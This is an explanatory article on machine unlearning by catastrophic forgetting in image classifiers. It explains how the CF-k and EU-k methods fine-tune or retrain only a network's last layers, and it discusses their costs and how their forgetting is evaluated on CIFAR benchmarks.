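# Unlearning by catastrophic forgetting: fine-tuning or retraining only the last layers of a network to remove training samples

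## What does it mean to remove training samples, and how could forgetting help?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training samples no longer influence it. One of the simplest ways to try this is to keep training the model on only the retained data so that it forgets the removed samples. This relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to readily lose what they learned earlier when they are trained further. Two methods apply this idea to only the last few layers. CF-k trains those layers further, while EU-k retrains them from scratch.

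The best-known reason to remove a sample from a model is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to erasure", entitles a person to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" where one of several grounds applies. Other reasons are unrelated to privacy. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) lists wrong labels, systematically biased data and poisoned samples, which an attacker plants to corrupt the model. It also cites work in which a small number of random wrong labels made a model much easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

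Deleting the file does not change the model, because a neural network computes its answers from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, without looking up the training data. The weights can also reveal individual records. Goel and colleagues cite studies in which attackers detected particular training records from a model's behaviour, or extracted them outright. An engineer cannot simply find the weights that belong to one person and reset them. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes tracing one individual's influence on the final weights as an open research problem.

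### Layers, epochs and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments use image classifiers. These networks are stacks of layers, and each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer below, then passes the result up. The numbers that describe an image inside the network are the image's features. The output layer turns the last set of features into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the network as f(x) = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) stands for the features that the earlier layers compute from the image x, and W and b are the weights of the output layer.

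Training usually begins with random weights. The training algorithm takes a small batch of samples, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights set by earlier training.

### The standard of comparison

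Unlearning begins by dividing the training data into a forget set, which contains the samples to remove, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The original model was trained on all the data. The retrained model is a new network trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so it contains no information specific to the forget set. Most researchers measure other methods against the retrained model.

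Two training runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights, because the starting weights and the order of the samples are random. Unlearning is therefore called exact if it yields the same distribution of models as retraining would, and inexact if it only approximates that distribution. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) consider an attacker who has the weights and can compute anything from them. They measure the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical, and prove that this gap is an upper bound on the information about the forget set that the attacker can extract.

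Closeness to one particular retrained model is an unreliable test of whether a method has removed the data. Goel and colleagues observe that a network with fresh random weights holds no information about the forget set, yet it is far from the retrained model in both weights and outputs. A method can therefore remove the data and still fail the comparison. A method could also pass without removing the data. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no sample in common can lead to arbitrarily similar weights.

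The only drawback of full retraining is its cost. Hayes and colleagues quote an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and an organisation that retrained for every deletion request would pay again each time. One cheaper exact method splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so that a request requires retraining only the model that saw the sample. But developers must split the data before the first training run, each part must be large enough to train a decent model, and requests spread across the parts can raise the cost towards that of full retraining.

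An inexact method has to forget the forget set, preserve the model's utility (its accuracy on retained and unseen data), and use clearly less compute than retraining, all at once. Achieving any one of these alone is trivial. Golatkar and colleagues note that overwriting all the weights with a constant removes every trace of the forget set, along with everything else the model learned. Doing nothing preserves utility without any compute.

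How much forgetting is enough depends on the purpose. To remove a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set, because the model should never repeat the labels of those samples. For privacy, they want the error to be only as high as that of a model retrained without those samples, because an unusually high error on one person's photograph would reveal that it had been removed.

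The usual test for privacy is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a sample was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues describe the unlearning version as a game. A challenger trains a model, picks a forget set and unlearns it. The challenger then tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a sample from the forget set or one that was never in the training data. The attacker receives the sample and the unlearned model and must say whether the sample came from the forget set.

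The basic attack in Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments uses only the loss, which tends to be lower on samples that a network has trained on. They train a small classifier on the losses of some forgotten and some unseen samples, then test whether it can tell which of the other samples were forgotten. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so it marks a perfect defence. In one test, the forget set was 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack was right about 65% of the time against the original model and 54% against the retrained one (both ResNets, a common network design). The gap between those two figures is a narrow range in which to judge any unlearning method, and the failure of such a simple attack is weak evidence of forgetting because a better one might succeed.

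### A whole class, a random sample, or wrong labels

The retrained model's behaviour on the forget set depends heavily on which samples are in the set. If they make up a whole class, the retrained model cannot predict that class, and Gao and colleagues record an accuracy of 0% on it. An unlearning method can easily match that accuracy without removing much from the network. One baseline that Golatkar and colleagues tried deletes only the row of the output layer that produces the score for the class. The error on the class rises to 100%, but every earlier layer stays exactly as it was.

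Removing a random sample is a different case. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines such a sample as an arbitrary subset, far smaller than the training set, whose members may come from many classes. The retrained model will still classify most of them correctly, because it has learnt from similar samples. Golatkar and colleagues give figures for a similar case, the removal of 100 images from a single class. Their retrained models misclassified only 19% of the removed images on CIFAR-10 and 15% on Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces, while the original models misclassified none. Unlearning therefore only has to remove the extra accuracy that came from memorising these images, and a method that raises the error on them to 100% has gone much too far.

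When the removed samples are mislabelled, the retrained model does better than the original. Goel and colleagues describe a hypothetical two-class task in which half the samples in each class carry the other class's label. A network can memorise them all and reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training data, yet do little better than chance on new samples. Once the mislabelled samples are removed, the remaining labels are all correct, so a retrained model should do far better. Erasure alone cannot make the original model perform as well, because it never learnt the task. They conclude that an unlearning method may need to be able to learn, and they expect methods that ignore the retain set to do poorly on such deletions. Continued training on the retain set meets at least this requirement.

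### From defect to tool

Researchers first described catastrophic forgetting as a defect. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits papers by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and by Ratcliff with bringing it to general attention. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involve the number one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 sums that involve the number two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. French contrasts this with an older experiment on human memory by Barnes and Underwood. People learnt to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learnt new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the old pairs gradually.

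French attributes forgetting to the shared weights that also let a network generalise to new inputs. Because a single set of weights stores everything the network knows, changing them to fit a new pattern also alters the answers to old ones. Training on the first sums moves the weights to values that fit those sums. Training on the second sums then moves them to different values, without any check that these still fit the first.

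Much of the later work tried to prevent this. Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, treat forgetting as damage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, define forgetting as the average change in test performance on earlier tasks from when the network learnt each one to the end of the sequence. They also argue that forgetting is sometimes welcome, as in machine unlearning.

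The unlearning method therefore leaves out the forget set and continues training on the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues included it among their baselines, with a slightly raised learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and called it "akin to catastrophic forgetting". Goel and colleagues cite French when they introduce CF-k. Training on the retain set has the advantage of rehearsing everything the model is supposed to keep. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) warns that without the retain set, catastrophic forgetting can affect the samples that should be kept, making it hard to preserve accuracy on them.

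It is much less clear whether forgetting removes the right samples. A network can fail at an old task and still carry traces of what it learnt. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the addition experiment with sets of 16 sums and saw the same collapse, from 16 correct answers to an average of 2.8 after five epochs on the new sums. They then retrained the network on the old sums, mixed with sums involving the number three, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three epochs. That rebound alone proves little, since the network learnt the sums involving three at a similar pace over the first five epochs. Over 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the old sums, although a control run had found the two sets equally hard, so some of the first training had survived.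 French adds that later work found cases in which the forgetting was more complete.

Such remnants are welcome in continual learning, but they may be the whole problem for a deletion request. Golatkar and colleagues point out that a network can forget a task while information about the data remains accessible in its weights, so even catastrophic forgetting does not meet their definition. Kurmanji and colleagues also distinguish forgetting a task from forgetting a training example.

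The retain set also usually resembles the forget set. McCloskey and Cohen's network went on to train on different sums, whereas a classifier that has to forget one photograph of a cat keeps training on thousands of others. According to French, McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappears in highly regular domains once a network has trained on a random sample of the domain, apparently because new items are so similar to old ones. Unlearning results are consistent with this finding. After Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set, their networks still classified all 100 removed images correctly on both CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, as the original models had. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also removed little when the forget set held aquarium fish and the retain set held other kinds of fish, though it preserved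 accuracy on the retained images. When the forget set is a whole CIFAR-10 class, the retain set contains no images of that class, and the network forgets more. Fine-tuning cut accuracy on the missing class from 94% to 48% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but only to 90% in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, and the retrained model scored zero in both.

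## How do CF-k and EU-k work, and what do they cost?

CF-k and EU-k train only the last k layers (those nearest the output) on the retain set, whereas full fine-tuning continues training every layer of the original model. Goel and colleagues proposed both as simple baselines in which a larger k produces more forgetting but takes more computing time. They chose the last layers because they expected these to hold more information specific to the training set, and because the early layers take the most computation.

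### The two algorithms

Both methods take the original model with its L layers, the retain set, a value for k, and the original training procedure (the rule for adjusting weights, the learning rates and the number of epochs). Neither needs the forget set.

EU-k, short for "exact-unlearning the last k layers", works as follows:

1. Copy the original model and freeze its first L − k layers, so that training cannot change their weights.
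2. Replace the weights of the last k layers with new random values.
3. Train those k layers on the retain set with the original procedure, for the full number of epochs.
4. Return the result, which consists of the old frozen layers with k newly trained layers on top.

CF-k, short for "catastrophically forgetting the last k layers", skips the reset:

1. Copy the original model and freeze its first L − k layers.
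2. Leave the last k layers at their current weights.
3. Train those k layers on the retain set with the original procedure, for about half as many epochs.
4. Return the result, which consists of the old frozen layers with k fine-tuned layers on top.

Let φ(x) stand for the features that the frozen layers compute from an image x, and g_θ for the last k layers with weights θ. Both methods search for the θ that minimises the average loss on the retain set R:

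(1/|R|) Σ ℓ(g_θ(φ(x)), y), summed over every sample (x, y) in R,

where y is the label and ℓ is the loss on one sample. When k = 1, g_θ(φ(x)) is simply the output layer Wφ(x) + b. At each training step, the algorithm works backwards from the output to find how each weight should change, and stops when it reaches the frozen layers.

Both methods have the same objective but start from different weights. EU-k has to relearn the task in the last k layers, which takes a full training run. CF-k starts from weights that already do the task, so it needs fewer epochs, but those weights also carry the forget set's influence, which only the further training can remove. With k = 1, this difference should disappear if both methods train for long enough. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gives the output layer's objective a single minimum under the usual classification loss,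 and both methods would eventually reach it. With a larger k there can be many minima, and the starting point may determine which one the training finds.

CF-k and EU-k don't use the forget set in their objective, so a developer can delete it before unlearning begins. Neither method directly raises the error on the removed samples, but some other methods do, such as NegGrad+. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compares NegGrad+ with CF-k and EU-k. NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, so it needs both sets.

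### Why EU-k is inexact

The word "exact" in EU-k's name applies only to the last k layers. EU-k trains these layers from scratch on the retain set, so they are exact if the frozen features are taken as given. But the original model learnt those features from all the data, including the forget set, whereas a fully retrained model would have learnt different features from the retain set alone. The new layers learn from the frozen features φ(x), so the forget set can still influence them indirectly.

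EU-k is generally inexact as long as some layers still hold weights learnt from the forget set. If k = L, EU-k becomes full retraining, so no such layers remain. CF-k with k = L becomes full fine-tuning, which is still inexact because it starts from weights learnt from the forget set.

### The original settings

Goel and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, with k set to 1, 10 or 50. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and kept 40,000 images of each for training. They trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using batches of 64 images, a weight decay of 0.00005 and a momentum of 0.9. With momentum, each adjustment also includes a fading average of earlier ones.

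The learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.005 in each training cycle, then jumped back to 0.01 for the next, which was twice as long. The original models, the retrained models and the reset layers in EU-k trained for 62 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 126 on CIFAR-100. CF-k trained for half as many epochs, which amounts to leaving out the last cycle, since that cycle takes up about half of the training. Consistent with this, the longer CF-k runs in the paper's appendix stop at 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 62 on CIFAR-100.

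Those jumps in the learning rate could push the weights away from their old values, so CF-k might cause forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning would not. Goel and colleagues tested this by replacing the repeated cycles with a single cycle between the same two rates, and their measures of forgetting hardly changed.

Running CF-k for half the epochs is a choice, and a shorter run may be enough. On CIFAR-10, six epochs of CF-k achieved most of the forgetting that 30 did. If the time per epoch stays the same, six epochs take less than a tenth of the time for full retraining.

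### What counts as the last k layers

An implementer first has to decide which layers count toward k. The 18 in ResNet-18 refers to 17 convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, and one output layer. The network also has normalisation layers between these, with a few weights of their own. After the first convolutional layer, the rest are grouped in pairs called residual blocks, and a shortcut carries each block's input past the pair. If k counts only the convolutional and output layers, then k = 10 means the output layer and the last nine convolutional layers, so the boundary falls in the middle of a block.

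The same k can cover very different shares of a network, depending on how layers are counted. Hsu and colleagues used k = 5 on ResNet-18 to mean the output layer and the four convolutional layers in the last two residual blocks. Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, also tested k = 5 on ResNet-18, but report that it covers only 2.37 million weights. That figure fits a count in which every separate array of weights is a "layer". The last five arrays are then the output layer's weights and its biases (the b in Wφ(x) + b), two small arrays from a normalisation layer, and the weights of a single convolutional layer. In the standard design, which has 11.2 million weights, these arrays make up about a fifth of the network, while Hsu and colleagues' version of k = 5 covers about 8.4 million weights, or three-quarters.

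The effect is even larger in VGG, an older design without shortcuts. Zuo and colleagues' k = 5 covers 6,666 weights there, because the fifth array from the end holds only the biases of the last convolutional layer. The next array holds that layer's main weights, and by k = 10 the total is 4.73 million. Doubling k from 5 to 10 therefore changes about 700 times as many weights, which a reader couldn't tell from the k values alone.

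In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to make models fairer or harder to fool, updating only the output layer "for implementation convenience". Their models ranged from logistic regression, which has only one layer, to ResNet-50. EU-k is exact for logistic regression, because retraining the output layer is full retraining, but in a ResNet it leaves every other layer unchanged. The appendix that describes the output-layer restriction also describes EU-k as reinitialising and retraining the complete model, which would make it identical to full retraining, the standard it is compared against.

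Other experiments use models that were first pretrained on a different dataset, and update the network's entire last block. EU-k then resets that block to its pretrained weights instead of random ones. If the pretraining dataset did not contain the forget set, those weights hold no information about it, so this reset removes as much from the block as a random one would. The block also starts with useful features, so it may have less to relearn. For a fair comparison, the retrained model should start from the same pretrained weights.

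Some authors use k for the number of frozen layers, the reverse of the original definition, so a larger k means that less of the network changes. Results at the same k are comparable only if the same layers were trained.

The length of training also varies. Hsu and colleagues ran both methods for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images. CF-k therefore saved no computation compared with EU-k, and the reset layers in EU-k had far fewer epochs to relearn the task than in the original experiments.

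### Keeping the frozen layers fixed

A layer's computation can still change after its weights are frozen, usually because of batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the layer calculates both from the current batch. It also keeps running averages of these statistics for classifying single images later. In common software, these averages keep changing after a developer freezes the weights, unless the developer also switches the layer to prediction mode.

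If the averages keep changing during unlearning, the supposedly frozen features drift, but if the averages stay fixed, they still include a contribution from the forget set. A developer could instead recompute them in one pass over the retain set, then fix them and train the last k layers. The averages would then exclude the removed images, although the frozen weights would still depend on those images. Goel and colleagues do not specify how they treated these statistics, so two faithful implementations of CF-k could produce somewhat different models.

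Momentum needs similar care in CF-k. It is a fading average of past weight updates, including some computed from forget-set samples, and a developer who resumes training from a saved checkpoint may load it along with the weights. The old average fades quickly (at a momentum of 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps), but resetting it to zero is simpler.

### What freezing saves

Most of the computation in a training step comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about the same size in each layer, one to find how the layer's weights should change and one to carry the calculation down to the layer below. Training a layer therefore takes about three times as much computation per image as the forward pass alone.

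A frozen layer does only one. It still needs the forward pass, because the last k layers take its features as their input, but it needs no backward pass, because nothing at or below it will change. If the last k layers account for a share s of the work in the forward pass, an epoch costs about

1/3 + (2/3)s

of an epoch of full training. Even when s is close to zero, freezing saves at most two-thirds of the work.

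Goel and colleagues measured much smaller time savings when they used both methods on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, to remove a whole class from a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Time | Share of retraining time |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 12.33 s | 100% |
| EU-10 | 10.78 s | 87% |
| EU-1 | 9.38 s | 76% |
| CF-10 | 5.22 s | 42% |
| CF-1 | 4.43 s | 36% |

EU-k trains for as many epochs as full retraining, so the difference in their running times shows the effect of freezing. Freezing everything except the output layer saved 2.95 seconds (24%), compared with the roughly 67% the formula predicts. Freezing the first half of the network saved 1.55 seconds (13%), compared with a predicted saving of about a third.

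Halving the number of epochs saved more time, a further 4.95 seconds with k = 1 and 5.56 seconds with k = 10. This was 63% of CF-1's total saving and 78% of CF-10's. Full fine-tuning for half the epochs would have taken roughly 6.2 seconds, only about a second more than CF-10. Most of CF-k's speed in this test came from starting with trained weights, which full fine-tuning also does.

The small size of the test probably explains part of the shortfall. A graphics processor does the arithmetic for a 20-layer network and a batch of tiny images very quickly, so much of the time may go to loading images and launching operations, which freezing barely reduces. The code may also have computed backward passes for frozen layers and discarded the results. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published times. In a larger network, where arithmetic takes most of the time, the savings should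 be closer to what the formula gives.

Both methods were still faster than most of the alternatives. In the same comparison, two methods from Golatkar and colleagues took about 142 seconds each and a third method, LCODEC, took 227 seconds, all far longer than retraining. A fourth, Amnesiac Unlearning, took only 1.72 seconds, but the resulting network did little better than guessing.

### Storing the features

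A developer can avoid most of the remaining work by storing the frozen features φ(x). If these never change, the network only has to compute them once for each retained image, and every later epoch can train the last k layers on the stored features. With k = 1, the total computation falls to little more than one forward pass over the retain set. Full retraining for 62 epochs takes about as much computation as 186 such passes, at three per epoch.

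Storing the features takes little space when k is small. In ResNet-18, the output layer takes in 512 numbers per image, so the features for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fill about 100 megabytes. Features from earlier in the network take more space. In the usual ResNet-18 for images of this size, the last two residual blocks take in 16,384 numbers per image, or about 3.3 gigabytes for the whole training set. Storing features also saves less time at this depth, because the last blocks still have to train in every epoch.

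This shortcut works only if the input images are the same in every epoch. Training often uses augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters each image every time it is used, so stored features would match only one version of it. A developer could store features for several versions or stop augmenting during unlearning, but stopping changes the training procedure and may reduce accuracy. Batch normalisation causes the same problem if it uses the current batch's statistics, because an image's features then depend on the other images in the batch.

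### Costs at a larger scale

Zuo and colleagues timed the methods on ResNet-18 and the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with forget sets that made up 5% to 20% of the training data. They measured the time until each method converged instead of fixing the number of epochs. EU-k and CF-k took between 40% and 72% of the time for full retraining, depending on k and the size of the forget set. To remove 5% of the data, full retraining took 1,190 seconds, EU-5 took 535 and CF-5 took 587.

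Zuo and colleagues found CF-k slower than EU-k in six of eight comparisons, the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found. The labels on the times may be swapped, because Zuo and colleagues define the methods correctly at first but later describe CF-k as the method that resets the layers when they discuss the results. The amount of data also doesn't explain some of the differences in time. Retraining took 951 seconds after 15% of the data was removed but 1,401 seconds after 20% was removed, even though fewer images remained. The experiment is better evidence that both methods save a moderate amount of time than that either one is faster.

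The number of samples to remove has little effect on the cost of an epoch, because both methods go through the whole retain set each time. Removing one photograph therefore costs about as much as removing a thousand. The exact method that splits the training data into parts has the opposite pattern. If a developer splits the data into P equal parts and has to remove n random samples, Goel and colleagues calculate that the expected number of parts to retrain is

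P(1 − (1 − 1/P)ⁿ).

If the training data is split into 20 parts, a single deletion affects one part, or about 5% of the data. A batch of 100 deletions affects 19.9 parts on average, so the developer has to retrain almost everything. CF-k and EU-k therefore compare best with splitting when deletion requests arrive in large batches. A developer can collect requests and run CF-k or EU-k once for all of them, but the legal duty to erase personal data promptly limits how long a request can wait.

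## How much did they forget in the first experiments, and what happened to accuracy?

In the first experiments, both methods forgot more as k grew, while accuracy on the unaffected classes hardly changed. Goel and colleagues measured forgetting by removing a whole class from a small classifier and by using a harder test they designed, the Interclass Confusion test, which uses deliberately mislabelled images. EU-1, which replaces only the output layer, did well at removing a class but failed the harder test.

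### Removing a whole class

The class-removal experiment used the five-class subset of CIFAR-10 and the 20-layer network from the timing comparison. The original network classified 98.0% of the images in one class correctly. Goel and colleagues removed that class with each method and measured the share again. The target is close to zero, because a retrained network would have been trained without the class.

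| Method | Images still assigned to the deleted class |
|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% |
| CF-1 | 18.3% |
| CF-10 | 15.6% |
| EU-1 | 9.6% |
| EU-10 | 2.0% |

Resetting the layers, as EU-k does, made more difference than training more of them. With k = 10, the share left by EU-k was 13.6 percentage points lower than the share left by CF-k. Going from one layer to ten lowered the share by 7.6 points for EU-k and 2.7 for CF-k. Part of EU-k's advantage may come from training for about twice as many epochs.

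The comparison also included four rival methods, two of them from Golatkar and colleagues. One of these two adds random noise to the weights, with less noise on the weights that matter most for the retained samples. The other treats the network as a roughly linear function of its weights, so that a developer can directly calculate how the weights would differ without the forget set. LCODEC also calculates a correction, but applies it only to a selected subset of the weights. Amnesiac Unlearning records how each training batch changed the weights, then subtracts the changes from every batch that contained a forgotten sample.

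None of the four was a practical alternative to retraining here. The first three were slower than retraining, and Amnesiac Unlearning ruined the network, probably because nearly every batch contained an image from the deleted class, so subtracting the affected batches undid almost all of the training. If a fifth of the images belong to that class, a random batch of 64 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing none.

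Goel and colleagues concluded that EU-k and CF-k outperform several popular inexact methods. This comparison supports their conclusion for one small task, but is weaker evidence of how the methods would rank on a large network.

### Why a lower test error can mean less forgetting

Test error is misleading for ranking methods in this experiment if the test images include the deleted class. A network that has forgotten the class is supposed to get those images wrong, but each one counts as an error.

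Suppose the five classes have equal numbers of test images. Let e be the error on the four retained classes and p the share of deleted-class images that the network still recognises. The overall test error is then

(4/5)e + (1/5)(1 − p).

If e is 5% for every method, and p takes the values in the table, the original model has a test error of 4.4%, CF-1 has 20.3% and EU-10 has 23.6%. EU-10 has the highest error only because it forgot the most. A fair comparison needs separate test errors for the retained classes and the deleted one.

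The share of images still assigned to the deleted class can also mislead if it is the only measure. A useless network that guessed evenly among five classes would assign 20% of the images to the deleted class, close to the 18.3% for CF-1. CF-1 differs from that network because it starts from a trained network and continues training on the four retained classes.

### Why class removal is an easy test

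A method can pass the class-removal test by changing very little of the network. The reason lies in how the output layer learns. Its score for class c on an image with features φ(x) is

z_c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c,

where w_c is the row of weights for that class and b_c is its bias, a constant that the layer adds for every image. The network turns the scores into probabilities p_c, and the usual loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the bias is

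p_c − 1 if c is the correct class, and p_c if it is not.

Training moves each bias against the slope, so each image raises the bias of its own class and lowers the biases of all the others. The retain set contains no images of the deleted class, so that class's bias can only fall, ignoring weight decay. A lower bias reduces the deleted class's score on every image, including images of that class that the network never sees during unlearning.

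In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived this effect and then tested what changing the bias alone could do. They subtracted a constant from the bias of one class in a trained ResNet-18 and left every other weight unchanged. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 cut accuracy on that class from 93.2% to zero in about 0.02 seconds. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the network could no longer mistake their images for the deleted class. The same method also reduced accuracy on the chosen class to zero on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, without reducing accuracy on the retained classes.

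This edit removes nothing from the features, yet it rates as an excellent unlearning method on the usual measures of accuracy and speed. Those measures therefore cannot distinguish removing a class from suppressing its score. Zheng and colleagues add that anyone who can inspect the weights can identify the deleted class from its unusually low bias. But full retraining also lowers this bias, so a low bias alone does not show that a method has failed.

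Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by starting from neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class's row of output weights comes to point in the same direction as that average. Assuming that the original model has this pattern, they show that changing only the output layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero while preserving accuracy on the rest. The forgotten class's features still form their own cluster, but its row of weights no longer lines up with that cluster.

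The experiments agree with the theory. Existing unlearning methods reached comparable accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained classes when restricted to the output layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class therefore cannot show whether a method has changed the features.

The slope of the loss may also explain why EU-1 left less of the class than CF-1 in the five-class experiment. EU-1's reset output layer starts by giving the deleted class a probability of around one in five on retained images, so the early training steps lower its score sharply. CF-1 starts from the original output layer, which already gives the deleted class a very low probability on most retained images, so each step lowers the score less. In both methods, this effect fades once retained images are unlikely to be classified as the deleted class. Some images of the deleted class may still score highest for that class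 at that point, which would explain the 9.6% that EU-1 left.

### The Interclass Confusion test

Goel and colleagues wanted a test that a method could not pass by suppressing one output. They first set out criteria that an evaluation of unlearning should meet, and found that no existing evaluation met all of them. The Interclass Confusion test, their alternative, plants a specific error in the original model and then checks whether unlearning removes it. It works as follows:

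1. Choose two classes, for example cats and dogs, and select some training images from each.
2. Swap the labels of the selected images, so that these cats carry the label "dog" and these dogs carry the label "cat".
3. Train the original model on the full training set, including the mislabelled images.
4. Make the mislabelled images the forget set and run the unlearning method. The retain set still contains correctly labelled images of both classes.
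5. Count how many cats the unlearned model classifies as dogs, and how many dogs it classifies as cats, judging each image by its true class.
6. Compare this count with the counts for the original model and a retrained model.

The count in step 5 can use two groups of images. On the forget set, it measures memorisation. The original model learnt the wrong labels for these images, so a high count after unlearning means that the model still predicts those labels. On unseen images of the same two classes, the count measures the generalised effect, which is how much the wrong labels damaged the model's overall ability to tell cats from dogs.

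A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might learn a good general boundary between cats and dogs but still remember some of the mislabelled images as exceptions. A privacy request concerns those remembered images, while a company that discovers bad labels in its data would care more about errors on new images, since its users encounter those.

In this test, the network has to separate the two classes correctly, so it must replace the wrong association with the right one. Lowering the bias of one class does not help. If the network becomes less likely to predict "cat", it will misclassify fewer dogs as cats but more cats as dogs, and the count includes errors in both directions. Accuracy on the retained cats would also fall.

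An evaluator can run the test using only the model's predictions, but someone must plant the wrong labels before training begins. A developer can therefore use it to assess an unlearning procedure on a specially trained model, but not to audit a model already in use.

If an unlearned model makes many more of these errors than the retrained model, the procedure has left traces of the images in the model. If the two counts match, the procedure has removed this particular error from the predictions, but other traces may remain.

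Kurmanji and colleagues later adopted the test's count of confusions between the two classes, along with a broader count of errors involving either class, and wrote that a successful method would make no such errors. Even retraining cannot meet that standard, because any classifier occasionally confuses similar classes in images it has not seen. The retrained models in the original experiments still made some of these errors.

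### How much memorisation CF-k removed

Goel and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-110 with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the number of forget-set images that each model assigned to the wrong one of the two classes. It also gives the share of the gap to retraining that each method closed, calculated as

(original count − unlearned count) / (original count − retrained count).

| Model | CIFAR-10: errors | CIFAR-10: gap closed | CIFAR-100: errors | CIFAR-100: gap closed |
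|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,016 | 0% | 395 | 0% |
| CF-10 | 1,226 | 68% | 325 | 21% |
| CF-50 | 569 | 93% | 86 | 93% |
| Retrained model | 390 | 100% | 64 | 100% |

The original and retrained models are far apart on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the original made nearly eight times as many errors as the retrained model, which leaves a wide range for judging unlearning methods. The range was much narrower with the simple membership inference attack in Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments.

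Training the last 50 layers brought CF-k close to retraining on both datasets, even though more than half of the network stayed frozen. Training only the last ten closed about two-thirds of the gap on CIFAR-10 but only a fifth on CIFAR-100, so a value of k that works on one dataset may do little on another.

Goel and colleagues' counts don't show why CIFAR-100 was harder for CF-10, but their results are compatible with two explanations. One is that CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so the retain set has far fewer correct examples from which to learn the boundary between the two classes. The other is that the network may store the wrong labels in earlier layers when it has to separate 100 classes. Too few epochs is an unlikely reason, since CF-k trained for about twice as many on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

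The percentages slightly overstate how well CF-50 worked. On CIFAR-10 it closed 93% of the gap but still made 179 more errors than retraining, or 46% more. On CIFAR-100 it made 22 more, or 34%. These extra errors matter for a deletion request because they suggest that the model still repeats labels it could only have learnt from the forget set. The totals also don't show which images account for the errors, so a person couldn't use them to check whether the model has forgotten their photograph.

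Mislabelled images may be easier to forget than ordinary ones. When a mislabelled cat is in the forget set, training on the many correctly labelled cats in the retain set counteracts the wrong label. This training does not counteract the label of an ordinary cat photograph, and in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning left accuracy on such images unchanged. A good score on the confusion test therefore shows that CF-k can correct a planted error, which is a different task from removing the small influence of a typical sample.

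### Why EU-1 fails the confusion test

EU-1 discards the entire output layer but still fails the confusion test, because the frozen layers also learnt from the wrong labels. During the original training, the network had to give a mislabelled cat a high score for "dog". It could do this by computing features for that image that resemble those of real dogs.

The new output layer then has to work with those features. To choose between cat and dog, it checks the sign of

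(w_cat − w_dog) · φ(x) + (b_cat − b_dog).

A positive value favours cat and a negative one favours dog, so the layer separates the two classes with a single flat boundary in feature space. EU-1 trains only on correctly labelled images and places the boundary where it best separates them. If the features of a mislabelled cat lie among those of the retained dogs, any boundary that classifies the dogs correctly also puts this cat on the dog side. The new layer then repeats the old error, although it was never trained on the wrong label.

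Class removal does not expose this weakness, because the network only has to give images of the deleted class any label other than the deleted one. The output layer can do that by lowering the deleted class's score, whatever the frozen features contain.

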